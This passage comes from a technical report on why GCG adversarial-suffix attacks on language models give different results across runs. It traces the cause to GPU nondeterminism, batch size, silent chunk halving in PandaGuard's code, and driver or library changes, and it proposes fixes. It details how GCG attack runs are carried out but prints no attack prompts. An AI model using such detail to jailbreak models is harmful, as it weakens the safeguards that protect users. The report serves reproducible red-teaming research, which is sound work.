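The order can also change because the software picks a different kernel. NVIDIA's cuDNN library, which supplies kernels for convolutions, has an option to time several algorithms on each new input size and keep the fastest. Timings fluctuate, so the library may choose a different algorithm in another run on the same machine. This option matters mainly for image models, since most language models contain no convolutions. PyTorch's compiler can cause a similar problem in attacks that use it, because it can time several versions of a matrix multiplication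 or a reduction and keep the fastest.

A third cause is the use of several streams, which are queues of work that the GPU can process at the same time. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026) documents the library that performs most matrix multiplications. It guarantees bitwise identical results on every run with the same toolkit version and the same type of GPU, but the guarantee does not apply when several streams are active. The library may then use a different implementation depending on which working memory it gets. An ordinary GCG run uses a single stream, so this exception matters mostly when someone runs several attacks at once inside one program.

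### The forward pass

According to Thinking Machines, the forward pass of a language model normally contains no atomic additions, so the same input always gives bitwise identical output. Its article supports this with a short test that multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in BF16 1,000 times and got the same bits each time. The test covers only one operation at one size, so it is weak evidence for a whole model.

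PyTorch lists the forward pass of all four of its attention implementations as deterministic. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, explain that attention and normalisation layers typically complete each reduction within one block during the forward pass. Activation functions work on one number at a time, so they involve no summation.

In matrix multiplication, when the output has few rows and columns but each entry is a long sum, a library may split each sum across several blocks, a method called split-K. Qiang and colleagues write that the multiplication can become nondeterministic in this case, while NVIDIA states that cuBLAS adds the pieces deterministically. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on whether the kernel combines the pieces in a fixed order. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS for these multiplications, so the claim about the forward pass is well supported for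 an ordinary model on a single GPU.

It does not extend to inputs of different shapes. Most kernels are not batch-invariant, so the result for one candidate can change with the number of candidates processed alongside it. It also does not automatically extend to a model split across several GPUs, which must also add up numbers from different devices. The varying verdicts in *Comparison requires valid measurement* came from models split this way.

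Two GCG runs that evaluate the same candidates in the same chunks on the same GPU should therefore get identical losses. If two runs with the same seed still diverge, the gradient is the first thing to check.

### The backward pass through attention

Attention gives each token a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To compute a token's output, the model compares that token's query with the keys of other tokens and uses the results to weight their values. In the backward pass, the gradient for a query is a sum over all the keys it was compared with.

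FlashAttention, a widely used family of fast attention kernels, assigns each thread block a group of keys. A block can add up the gradients for its own keys and values, but the gradient for a query needs a contribution from every block that the query touched:

$$dQ_i = \sum_{c=1}^{C} dQ_i^{(c)}$$

Here $dQ_i$ is the gradient for query $i$, and $C$ is the number of groups of keys. By default the blocks add their contributions atomically, so the rounding of $dQ_i$ can change from run to run.

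Qiang and colleagues measured the effect on NVIDIA H800 GPUs by running the same backward pass ten times. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged 0.00049 when each token could attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models, and 0.00024 when every token could attend to every other. The deviation was zero in FlashAttention's deterministic mode. The inputs were random numbers, so these values cannot be compared directly with the gaps between gradient entries in an attack. In *FoldAttention*, Achanta (2026) found that nondeterministic kernels gave bit-identical results across repeated runs on at most 8% of the input shapes tested.

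These studies were about training, where sequences are long. Qiang and colleagues benchmarked sequences of 512 to 16,384 tokens, while an attack prompt may have only a hundred or so. If each block handles 128 keys, as in one configuration they describe, each query receives one contribution in a prompt of up to 128 tokens and at most two in a prompt of up to 256. Floating-point addition gives the same result for $a+b$ and $b+a$, so two contributions added to an empty total produce the same bits in either order. Order can matter only for queries from the 257th token onwards, which receive three or more contributions.

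By this reasoning, many short attacks should get identical query gradients on every run, even with atomic additions. But some kernels use smaller blocks, and a long system prompt can easily take the total past 256 tokens. In many recent models, several queries also share one key, and Achanta notes that the key and value gradients then need their own sums. No published study appears to have measured how often gradients repeat at typical attack lengths. A researcher can check by computing the gradient for one fixed prompt a hundred times and comparing the bits. Two repetitions are too few, because the blocks may happen to finish in the same order both times.

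### Embedding lookups and the one-hot product

The other common source of atomic additions in a backward pass is the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. An ordinary lookup copies the row for each token in the prompt. The backward pass adds the gradient at each position to the row for that position's token, which is called a scatter addition. If a token occurs several times, several threads add to the same row. With nanoGCG's starting suffix of repeated x's, up to 20 positions could add to one row.

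The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists the backward pass of an embedding lookup and several scatter and index additions as normally nondeterministic on a GPU. An index addition also adds values to rows selected by a list, which can contain the same row more than once.

GCG does not use a lookup for the suffix. Code from the original implementation, reproduced in an article on Starlog, multiplies the one-hot matrix by the embedding table instead. Write $X$ for the one-hot matrix, $W$ for the embedding table and $E = XW$ for the resulting embeddings. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $E$, the gradient with respect to $X$ is

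$$\nabla_X \mathcal{L} = G\,W^{\top}, \qquad g_{i,v} = \sum_{d} G_{i,d}\,W_{v,d}.$$

Each entry $g_{i,v}$ belongs to one position and one vocabulary token, so different positions never add to the same entry, even if they hold the same token. cuBLAS computes the sum over the embedding components $d$ as part of an ordinary matrix multiplication, in a fixed order on a single stream.

GCG would need this product even if determinism didn't matter, because it needs a separate slope for every vocabulary token at every position. A lookup gives gradients only for the tokens already in the prompt and merges positions that share a token. The product also doesn't remove variation already in $G$, so if the attention layers give a slightly different $G$ on each run, the slopes will differ too.

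### Determinism settings in PyTorch and cuBLAS

The command `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch choose a deterministic version of each operation where one exists and stop with an error where none does. It promises the same output for the same input only on the same software and hardware. An option called `warn_only` replaces the error with a warning. For attention, the difference between the two modes is larger than the name suggests, as this summary of PyTorch's documentation shows:

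| Attention implementation | Backward pass by default | With the setting on | With `warn_only=True` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | deterministic | deterministic | deterministic |
| FlashAttention | can vary | deterministic | can vary |
| Memory-efficient | can vary | deterministic | can vary |
| cuDNN | can vary | unavailable | can vary |

The math implementation uses PyTorch's standard operators and, according to the documentation, is deterministic when the setting is on. The other three are fused kernels, which combine several operations into one. With `warn_only=True`, they print a single warning and still run their nondeterministic code. A paper could therefore accurately report that deterministic algorithms were enabled even though its gradients varied from run to run.

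NVIDIA's TAO, a toolkit for training vision models, uses `warn_only=True` and works around the problem by forcing the math implementation of attention. But NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* cautions that some other operations remain nondeterministic.

Turning the setting on can also change an attack's result, because it disables cuDNN attention even in forward passes, which were already deterministic. An attack that was using cuDNN attention will then compute its candidate losses with a different kernel, which rounds differently. The new run will be repeatable, but it may not match the old one.

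The setting does not fix any seeds, and it cannot control kernels from outside PyTorch. TAO has a separate switch for one such kernel, and FlashAttention-3 has its own deterministic mode. The setting also does not detect operations that write to overlapping memory, where the order of the writes can affect the result.

PyTorch's documentation is inconsistent about index additions. The command's page lists them as deterministic once the setting is on, but an example in the general guide shows one raising an error. NVIDIA relies on a deterministic version in TAO, which suggests that the example is out of date. The command's page also lists `NLLLoss`, which computes part of a cross-entropy loss, among the operations that raise an error. Running one step of the attack without `warn_only` will show whether this error applies to its loss.

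cuBLAS has a separate environment variable, `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG`, which a user sets before starting the program. It fixes the working memory available to the library and so restores identical results when several streams are active. Of the two suitable values NVIDIA gives, `:4096:8` takes about 24 MiB of extra GPU memory, which is negligible beside a model of several gigabytes, and `:16:8` may reduce speed. PyTorch's developers advised users in an older edition of the documentation to set the variable from CUDA 10.2 onwards, but it no longer appears in the 2026 guide. Setting it should make no difference for an attack on a single stream, but has little downside.

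### What determinism costs an attack

Most published measurements of how much deterministic computation slows things down come from training. Qiang and colleagues report that FlashAttention-3's deterministic backward pass can process up to 37.9% less data per second, which means it takes up to 61% longer. In Achanta's tests, the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 took 24% and 19% longer than the default modes.

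GCG should slow down much less, because it runs only one backward pass for every 512 candidates. If that pass takes as long as evaluating ten candidates, it accounts for about 2% of the step, and making it 61% slower adds only about 1% to the total time. The math implementation is slower and uses more memory than the fused kernels, and forcing it throughout would also slow down the forward passes, which take up most of the step. Using FlashAttention with the full setting, without `warn_only`, avoids most of that extra time and memory.

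Newer kernels may remove the speed penalty. Achanta's FoldAttention rounds each contribution to a common grid before adding it. On a grid with steps of 0.01, for example, the contributions 0.237, 0.114 and 0.352 become the whole numbers 24, 11 and 35. Whole numbers add exactly, so the total is 70, or 0.70, in any order. The real kernel uses a far finer grid and calculates the spacing beforehand so that the total cannot overflow. On eight shapes taken from real models, its backward pass was on average 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic kernel. It runs only on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

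### Determinism levels in CUB

CUB is an NVIDIA library of basic building blocks for GPU programs. Since version 3.1 of the package that contains it, programmers can choose among three levels of determinism for a reduction:

- `not_guaranteed` allows atomic additions. It is usually the fastest, especially for small inputs, because one kernel can do the whole reduction.
- `run_to_run`, the default, adds the numbers in a fixed tree. Each thread adds its own elements, groups of threads combine their sums, each block combines those, and a second kernel adds the results of the blocks. The result is the same on every run with the same GPU and launch settings.
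- `gpu_to_gpu` gives the same result on different GPUs as well. It sorts the numbers by exponent into a fixed number of ranges, three by default, and accumulates each range separately.

NVIDIA reports that `gpu_to_gpu` takes 20% to 30% longer on large problems, based on measurements on an H200 GPU. This setting does not affect matrix multiplications in cuBLAS or the sums inside a fused attention kernel.

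### An earlier study of image classifiers

Researchers studied these questions in the training of image classifiers before they came up for attacks on language models. In *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision*, Eryılmaz, Koraş and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on small everyday images (CIFAR-10), photographs of cracked concrete (SDNET2018) and mammograms (CBIS-DDSM). They used five seeds and two optimisers (Adam and SGD), which update the model's weights. Using the same software and hardware throughout, they trained each combination 10 to 20 times with nondeterministic kernels and once with deterministic ones, for 480 runs in all.

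The table gives the difference between the best and worst scores among nondeterministic runs with the same seed and optimiser. It shows this difference as a range, from the smallest to the largest across the ten combinations of seed and optimiser.

| Dataset | Repetitions per combination | Measure | Best minus worst, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | accuracy | 0.42 to 1.81 |
| SDNET2018 | 15 | F1 score | 0.21 to 1.19 |
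| CBIS-DDSM | 10 | area under the ROC curve | 1.00 to 4.77 |

The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

The 4.77 points must be the difference between the best and worst nondeterministic runs, although the paper's text describes it as a gap between deterministic and nondeterministic runs. The deterministic run for that combination scored 76.56, and every SGD run on the mammograms scored between 73.73 and 79.35, so none differed from it by more than 2.83 points. The average of the nondeterministic runs differed from the deterministic score by only 0.67 points.

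Deterministic training took about 15% to 30% longer than nondeterministic training on CIFAR-10. On the mammograms, it took anywhere from slightly less time to about 20% more.

These results show that unintended nondeterminism alone can move a published score by several points, but they do not show how much GCG's results should be expected to vary. Training applies each gradient directly to the model's weights, so small differences can build up over thousands of updates. GCG does not change the weights and uses the gradient only to make its shortlists.

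## Batch size, and what happens when memory runs out

Even on one GPU with fixed software, the losses in a GCG run are guaranteed to repeat bit for bit only if the repeat run uses the same batch size, meaning the number of candidates the model processes together. PandaGuard's implementation adjusts the batch size to the available memory and does not record it.

### Batch invariance

*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), which is about the automated writing of GPU kernels, gives a formal definition. Write $K(B)_i$ for the output that kernel $K$ computes for the input at position $i$ of batch $B$. Suppose the same input is at position $i$ in one batch and at position $j$ in another batch, $B'$. The kernel is batch-invariant if, for every such pair of batches,

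$$K(B)_i \equiv K(B')_j,$$

where $\equiv$ means equal in every bit. The size of the batch, the other inputs in it and the position of the input must all make no difference.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also defines a weaker property, position invariance. A kernel is position-invariant if moving an input to another place in a batch of the same size does not change the result for that input. Most of the standard kernels examined in the paper are position-invariant but not batch-invariant.

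Their example is a kernel that sums rows of four numbers on a GPU with two processing units. With one row, the kernel gives each unit half of it and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four rows, both units have enough work without splitting any row, so each sums whole rows in the order $((a+b)+c)+d$. In BF16, a row containing 256, 0, 1 and 1 would give 258 in the small batch and 256 in the large one. Each batch size gives the same answer on every run, so a test that repeats one batch would not reveal the difference.

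The same thing happens in the three parts of a language model that add up many numbers.

RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries, which requires one sum per token. Thinking Machines explains that the usual kernel assigns whole vectors to each processing unit, and splits a vector's sum across several units only when there are too few vectors to occupy them all. A chunk of 233 candidates with 100 tokens each has 23,300 vectors, while a single candidate has 100, which may be few enough on a large GPU for the kernel to split each sum.

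**Matrix multiplication.** The library divides the output into tiles, and each thread block normally computes all the sums in one tile. For a layer with 4,096 outputs and tiles of 128 × 128, the chunk of 233 candidates has 5,856 tiles, but the single candidate has only 32, which would leave much of a large GPU idle. The library may then use split-K, which divides each sum between blocks. It may also switch to a smaller matrix instruction, within which the hardware can add the terms in a different order.

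In attention, each query needs a sum over many keys. When there are too few queries to keep the GPU busy, the kernel divides the keys as well, for instance 1,000 keys into four groups of 250. If the number of groups depends on the batch, the order of addition does too. Thinking Machines fixes the size of each group instead of the number of groups, so 1,000 keys always form three groups of 256 and one of 232.

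Caching can also change how keys are grouped. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 and handles cached keys separately from new ones. With 80 cached and 48 new keys, it needs three blocks for the cached keys and two for the new ones, whereas 128 keys processed together fill exactly four. By default, nanoGCG caches the keys and values of the text before the suffix. Turning the cache off can change the last digits of every loss, even though the result should be mathematically the same.

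A short test by Thinking Machines shows the effect in one operation. It multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. The two results for the shared row differed by as much as 1,669. This difference exaggerates the problem, because the test added products as large as a million that mostly cancelled out, which makes rounding errors large relative to the result.

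A model's results can depend on batch size even if each of its kernels is batch-invariant, because the software may select a different kernel for a different batch size. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found no way to tell from the source code whether two kernels would give the same results. In one model, 18 configurations of the same operation gave identical bits. In another case, two tile widths for attention gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities. Measurement is therefore needed to tell whether a change from 233 candidates to 116 alters the losses on a particular GPU.

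### Batch-invariant text generation

Thinking Machines tested the effect on whole responses in 2025. It gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times. Each time, it generated 1,000 tokens, always taking the most likely next token. The responses included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When Thinking Machines used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

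A text-generation server batches whatever requests are waiting, so the batch size changes with the load. The drop from 80 texts to one is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, though it comes from one prompt and one model. Xin and colleagues tested more broadly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that changing only the server's load changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 problems (2.5%).

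Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the size of the batch. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improvement to the attention kernel reduced the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds, 62% more than the standard time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another text-generation program.

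Later measurements of deterministic modes are less favourable. Xin and colleagues served two larger models on four H100 GPUs under various loads. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for deterministic output forces every request in the same batch through the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in the paper's example. Xin and colleagues' own system keeps the fast kernels but fixes the values that determine which one runs, and it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard modes.

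Both programs now offer batch invariance as a setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as beta and lists the models on which the developers have verified it, including several from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The mode at first required an NVIDIA H100 or newer, but now runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six attention implementations that work with its mode.

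Users should still test their own model. In the student report *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first batch-invariant code on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant. They did not test the model for which the developers claimed success, and vLLM has since changed the code and extended its list of models.

The documentation of both modes covers text generation and does not mention backward passes. Batch-invariant training is possible. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for both training and inference, with little loss of speed. But GCG hardly needs a batch-invariant backward pass. PandaGuard's code computes the gradient for one suffix at a time, so the chunk size affects only the candidate losses, not the shape of the gradient calculation.

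### Chunk size and search width

"Batch size" can mean either the search width or the chunk size, so someone who runs out of GPU memory might halve the search width by mistake and change the attack.

| | Search width from 512 to 256 | Chunk size from 512 to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates drawn per step | 256 | 512 |
| Candidates drawn in 250 steps | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| Random numbers used per step | half as many | the same |
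| Result in exact arithmetic | can change | stays the same |
| Rounding | can change | can change |

Halving the search width leaves the attack half as many candidates to choose from, so the best one tends to have a higher loss. It can also change the random draws. PandaGuard's code chooses where to make each swap by generating one random number for every candidate and suffix position (10,240 numbers for 512 candidates and 20 positions), then draws a rank for each candidate. With half as many candidates, the same seed may assign different positions and ranks even to those that remain. The chunk size does not affect the random numbers because the code applies it only after drawing all the candidates.

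### When memory runs out

The model's weights take a fixed amount of memory, but the memory for its output grows with the number of candidates in a chunk. PandaGuard's code computes logits at every token, although the loss uses only those that predict the target. For 233 candidates with 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 128,000, these logits take about 6 GB in a 16-bit format. All 512 candidates would need about 13 GB. An eight-billion-parameter model already takes 16 GB for its weights, so a 24 GB card could process 233 candidates at once only if everything else fitted into the remaining 2 GB.

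PandaGuard, whose GCG settings have the same names as nanoGCG's, deals with a lack of memory as follows:

1. The chunk size starts at the number of surviving candidates, unless the user has set `batch_size`.
2. The code runs the candidates through the model in chunks of this size.
3. If the GPU runs out of memory, the code frees its cached memory, halves the chunk size, rounding down, and starts again with the first candidate.
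4. It repeats this until all the candidates have a loss. If the chunk size reaches zero, the attack stops with an error.

Suppose 233 of the 512 candidates survive the tokeniser check. A GPU with enough memory evaluates all 233 in one pass. A smaller GPU runs out of memory on the first attempt, so the code halves the chunk size to 116 and evaluates two chunks of 116, then the one remaining candidate by itself.

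This is not a rare accident. Halving an odd number and rounding down always leaves a remainder of one. If odd and even counts are equally common, a card that needs one halving will evaluate a candidate alone in about half of the steps, or 125 out of 250. More generally, after $k$ failures with $n$ survivors, the chunk size is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{2^k} \right\rfloor$$

and, as long as the chunks are larger than $2^k$, the last one contains the remainder of $n$ divided by $2^k$. With 233 survivors the remainder is still one after two failures (four chunks of 58) and after three (eight chunks of 29).

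The attack then picks the lowest of 233 losses. One of them is computed for a single candidate, using matrix multiplications with 100 rows, compared with 11,600 for a chunk of 116. On the large card, all 233 losses come from calculations of the same shape. The two cards may therefore rank two candidates differently, even if they are the same type of GPU and differ only in how much memory is free.

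The difference can also appear between two runs on one machine. If another program uses some of the GPU's memory during the second run, a chunk that fit in the first run may not fit in the second. PandaGuard's code prints no message when it reduces the chunk, and at the next step it starts again from the full number of survivors. A researcher who has fixed every seed and turned on deterministic algorithms could therefore see two runs diverge and find nothing in the output to explain it.

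The routine does not mix losses from different attempts, because each new attempt discards the results of the failed one. It also reduces the chunk size after two other errors, an unsupported cuDNN operation and running out of CPU memory, so a smaller chunk does not prove that the GPU was full.

### Why the shape changes at every step

Even with plenty of memory, the first dimension of the input changes at almost every step, because it is the number of candidates that survive the tokeniser check. A substituted token may pass the check next to a complete word but fail next to a word fragment because the two merge. Since the suffix and the random draws change at each step, 233 candidates might survive at one step and 301 at the next.

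The check involves no rounding, so two runs that have the same suffix and draw the same candidates will keep the same ones. Their batch shapes will match until the runs choose different suffixes, after which the shapes usually differ. Turning the check off would keep the number of candidates at 512 but let unreachable sequences through.

In GCG, all the candidates in a step have the same number of tokens, so only the number of candidates in each chunk varies. This makes the problem simpler than on a text-generation server, where requests of different lengths share a batch.

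### Halving or multiplying by 0.9

A comment in PandaGuard's code credits the memory routine to Accelerate, a Hugging Face library that helps PyTorch programs run on different hardware. Accelerate's version no longer matches PandaGuard's. A copy of Accelerate's code saved in May 2026 multiplies the batch size by 0.9 after each failure and rounds down, but *Memory Utilities*, Hugging Face's guide to the function, describes halving it. The guide dates from around version 1.10.1, so it and the saved code may belong to different releases, but anyone who relies on the guide could expect the wrong batch sizes.

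The table applies both rules to 233 candidates on cards that can hold different numbers of them at once.

| Most candidates that fit | Chunks with halving | Failures | Chunks with × 0.9 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 233 | 0 | 233 | 0 |
| 200 | 116, 116, 1 | 1 | 188, 45 | 2 |
| 120 | 116, 116, 1 | 1 | 109, 109, 15 | 7 |
| 60 | 58, 58, 58, 58, 1 | 2 | 56, 56, 56, 56, 9 | 13 |

Multiplying by 0.9 gives a chunk size closer to the largest that fits and, in these examples, leaves no candidate in a chunk by itself. It also fails more often before it finds a size that works. If an attack restarts the search at every step, seven failures per step would add up to 1,750 over 250 similar steps. Two laboratories with identical GPUs could get different chunk sizes simply because one uses PandaGuard's routine and the other has replaced it with Accelerate's current one.

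### Averaging a loss over a batch

In some attacks, batch size matters for a reason largely unrelated to the order of addition. In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, Redgrave and Crum studied attacks that slightly change an image's pixels so that a classifier mislabels it. They attacked four classifiers on a set of 10,000 images, with batch sizes from 1 to 128, and averaged each result over five runs.

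Larger batches made the attacks weaker. In the most extreme case, an attack with 32 gradient steps succeeded on 94.54% of images when it processed them one at a time and on 85.47% in batches of 128. The difference disappeared when Redgrave and Crum summed the losses in each batch instead of averaging them.

With an average over $N$ images, the gradient for image $n$ is

$$\nabla_{x_n}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_m\right) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_{x_n}\mathcal{L}_n,$$

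because the other images' losses do not depend on $x_n$. In a batch of 128 every gradient is 128 times smaller. Redgrave and Crum attribute the weaker attacks to these vanishing gradients.

Their explanation is probably incomplete. The attacks they describe either divide the gradient by its length or use only the sign of each entry, and both operations remove a constant factor such as 1/128. The factor could still matter if it made some entries small enough to round to zero, or if the software put a lower limit on the length before dividing. The experiment shows that averaging caused the loss of strength, but not how.

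Rounding to zero is a more realistic danger in FP16. The format can represent a gradient entry of 0.000002, but dividing that entry by 128 gives about 0.000000016, which rounds to zero. Redgrave and Crum also ran the attacks with 16-bit numbers and found that the attacks were weaker at every batch size. Summing the losses helped again with large batches.

Ordinary GCG avoids this problem. PandaGuard averages the loss over the target tokens of each candidate separately, so the chunk size does not affect the loss, and the gradient comes from a single suffix. An embedding-space attack that works on several prompts at once is more vulnerable to it. If the attack uses plain gradient descent on an average loss, with a step size of 0.1 and eight prompts, each prompt's embeddings move as if the step size were 0.0125. The attack would then perform differently at another batch size even in exact arithmetic.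 Summing the losses, or multiplying the average by the number of prompts, corrects this.

### Evidence from image generation

No published study appears to have measured how chunk size affects the losses in a GCG run. The most thorough comparison of single and batched computation comes from image generation. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) used six models to generate images one at a time and then in batches, usually of eight, with the same prompts and seeds. Repeating a run with the same batches always gave bitwise identical images, so any difference between the single and batched images came from the batching.

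The table shows results for sets of 100 prompts. The similarity score, SSIM, is 1 for two identical images. Diffusion models create a whole image by removing noise in steps, while autoregressive models produce it token by token, as a language model writes text.

| Model | Type | Format | Mean similarity to the single image | Identical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | diffusion | BF16 | 1.000 | all |
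| FLUX 3 Klein | diffusion | BF16 | 0.999 | none |
| SDXL | diffusion | BF16 | 0.876 | none |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | diffusion | BF16 | 0.875 | none |
| HiDream-O1 | diffusion | FP8 | 0.686 | none |
| Emu3.5 | autoregressive | BF16 | 0.598 | none |
| Janus-Pro-7B | autoregressive | BF16 | 0.418 | none |

Most of the changed images were as good as the originals. Some were worse, including a scoreboard whose digits were correct in the single image and wrong in the batched one.

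These scores cannot predict the size of the error in a candidate's loss, because an image model builds on its earlier results over many steps, while GCG computes each candidate's loss in one pass. The study also found that the first operation to differ in Janus-Pro-7B was an RMSNorm layer. When Conde and colleagues ran that operation separately at 62 positions in the token sequence, the single and batched results differed at only one position, in 11 of 8,192 numbers, by at most 0.00098. In one full run, they eliminated all the differences in the generated tokens, but only by correcting normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention together.

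Going from a single image to a batch of eight had a much larger effect than increasing the batch size further. For Qwen-Image in BF16, the similarity to the single image was 0.875 with batches of eight and 0.853 with batches of 32. If GCG behaves similarly, the one candidate left in a chunk by itself is a greater concern than the difference between chunks of 233 and 116. This is only a guess, because a single GCG candidate contains enough tokens to keep a GPU fairly busy.

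The number of images in a batch also mattered more than which images they were. Conde and colleagues placed four test prompts in batches of eight, with two different sets of other prompts and at three different positions. For each prompt, the batched results were identical to one another but differed from the single-image result.

Some 8-bit models are an exception. The FP8 version of Qwen-Image uses one scale for all the intermediate values in a batch, so an unusually large value in one image changes the rounding of the others. In an attack on a language model quantised this way, a candidate's loss could depend on which other candidates share its chunk. The INT8 versions in the study quantise only the weights, which are the same for every batch.

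### Keeping the shape constant

The simplest remedy is to set a fixed chunk size that fits on the smallest card involved. If the chunk size is 64, for example, every card splits 233 surviving candidates into chunks of 64, 64, 64 and 41. An out-of-memory failure at this size should stop the run with an error, because silently reducing the chunk size would bring the problem back.

The size of the last chunk still varies from step to step. The attack can keep it constant by padding the chunk with copies of one candidate, 23 in this case, and ignoring the copies' losses when it picks the best candidate. It then evaluates 256 sequences instead of 233, about 10% more. A chunk size of one would also keep the shape constant, without padding, but would need 233 separate passes.

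Padding works only if the kernels are position-invariant. According to Zhao and colleagues, this is true of the matrix multiplication, RMSNorm and softmax kernels they use. It is not true of attention that splits the keys between blocks, or of the usual way of summing results from several GPUs. Padding also does not help with an FP8 model that uses one scale for the whole chunk.

Where padding works, it is likely to be faster than batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues use the same idea to generate text. One step with 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with their padded version and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. The extra time would slow GCG considerably, because forward passes take up most of every step. For matrix multiplication alone, Thinking Machines measured a performance loss of only about 20% compared with cuBLAS, while Zhao and colleagues found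 that some shapes took up to 36 times as long.

A laboratory that keeps the automatic reduction in chunk size should at least record how many candidates survived, the chunk size that finally worked and how many attempts failed at each step. These three whole numbers are enough, and a 250-step run would produce only 750 of them. Comparing the records of two runs would show whether they first differed at a step where their chunks also differed.

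The researcher can also test the effect of chunk size directly, which takes little compute. The test saves the 233 candidates from one step, computes their losses in chunks of 233, 116, 64 and 1, and compares the bits. If all four sets of losses match, chunk size is an unlikely cause of any difference at that step. If they don't, the largest discrepancy shows how close two candidates' losses must be for chunk size to reverse their order. The result applies only to the GPU and software stack used in the test. Zhao and colleagues likewise limit their guarantee to fixed hardware, kernel versions and number formats.

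## Changes of driver, library version and GPU model

A GCG run with fixed seeds, deterministic kernels and a constant chunk size can still give different losses after a software update or on another GPU, usually because a different kernel performs the same operation. Every layer of the software stack can affect which kernel runs, but the driver probably matters less than researchers often assume.

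### The driver

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists driver versions, GPU models and library updates among the things that can change a model's numerical behaviour. The evidence it cites concerns versions of the deep-learning framework, not the driver.

Whether a driver update can change a kernel depends on how the driver gets the kernel's machine code. According to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*, a GPU library can contain cubins, which are machine code for a particular type of GPU, and PTX, an intermediate language that must be compiled into machine code. If the library has a cubin that is compatible with the GPU, the driver loads it. Otherwise, the driver compiles the PTX when the program starts to use it.

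A driver update doesn't change a cubin that matches the GPU, so the GPU should execute the same instructions as before. With PTX, the instructions can change because the driver contains the PTX compiler. The driver caches the compiled code and discards it after an upgrade so that programs benefit from the new compiler.

NVIDIA documents these steps, but it is an inference that a new compiler changes the rounding. The inference is plausible because a compiler can, for example, merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 becomes 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The merged instruction subtracts 5.60 before rounding and gives 0.0088.

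The driver's compilation of PTX matters mainly when the GPU is newer than the library. NVIDIA expects cuBLAS to work on most future GPUs because the driver can compile its PTX, so a laboratory that runs old libraries on a new GPU may depend on the driver to compile its matrix multiplication code. On GPUs with compute capability (NVIDIA's version number for a GPU's features) 10.0 or higher, the driver can also adapt a cubin to a related GPU in the same family. NVIDIA describes this as separate from compiling PTX and does not mention any effect on rounding.

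To check whether compilation by the driver affects an attack, a researcher can set the environment variable `CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT=1`, which makes the driver ignore the cubins and compile the PTX instead. A program that contains no PTX will fail with this setting. If a saved set of candidates gives bit-identical losses with and without the setting, compilation by that driver does not change the losses for those candidates. A more direct test is to save the losses, update only the driver, and compute them again.

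No known controlled test isolates the effect of driver version, either for gradient attacks or for language models in general. Reports from practice are hard to interpret. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) mentions unspecified "issues" after CUDA driver updates in preliminary experiments. The study then used CUDA 10.2, a toolkit version, throughout. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Compatibility*, every minor release of the toolkit raised the minimum driver version until CUDA 11.1, so people who upgraded the toolkit often had to upgrade the driver too. A change in results could therefore have come from either. The toolkit seems the more likely cause, because it brings new kernels.

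A driver update could also affect an attack without changing any kernel. The driver itself uses some GPU memory, and the amount may vary between versions. If a new driver leaves slightly less memory free, a chunk that used to fit may no longer fit, and PandaGuard's code would halve it. This is an inference from the code, and nobody appears to have reported a case.

NVIDIA documents one way that free memory can affect arithmetic. cuBLAS can emulate 64-bit multiplication using numbers with fewer bits, but it switches to its ordinary routine if it cannot get enough memory. Attacks on language models rarely use 64-bit numbers, so this will seldom affect them.

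### CUDA libraries

cuBLAS contains many kernels for matrix multiplication. They differ in the size of their tiles and in how many thread blocks share a sum. The library chooses between them with heuristics, which are built-in rules that try to predict the fastest kernel for the given matrices and GPU. A new release can contain different rules or a new version of the same kernel, and either can change the order of addition.

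NVIDIA guarantees bitwise identical results from cuBLAS on every run if all of these conditions hold:

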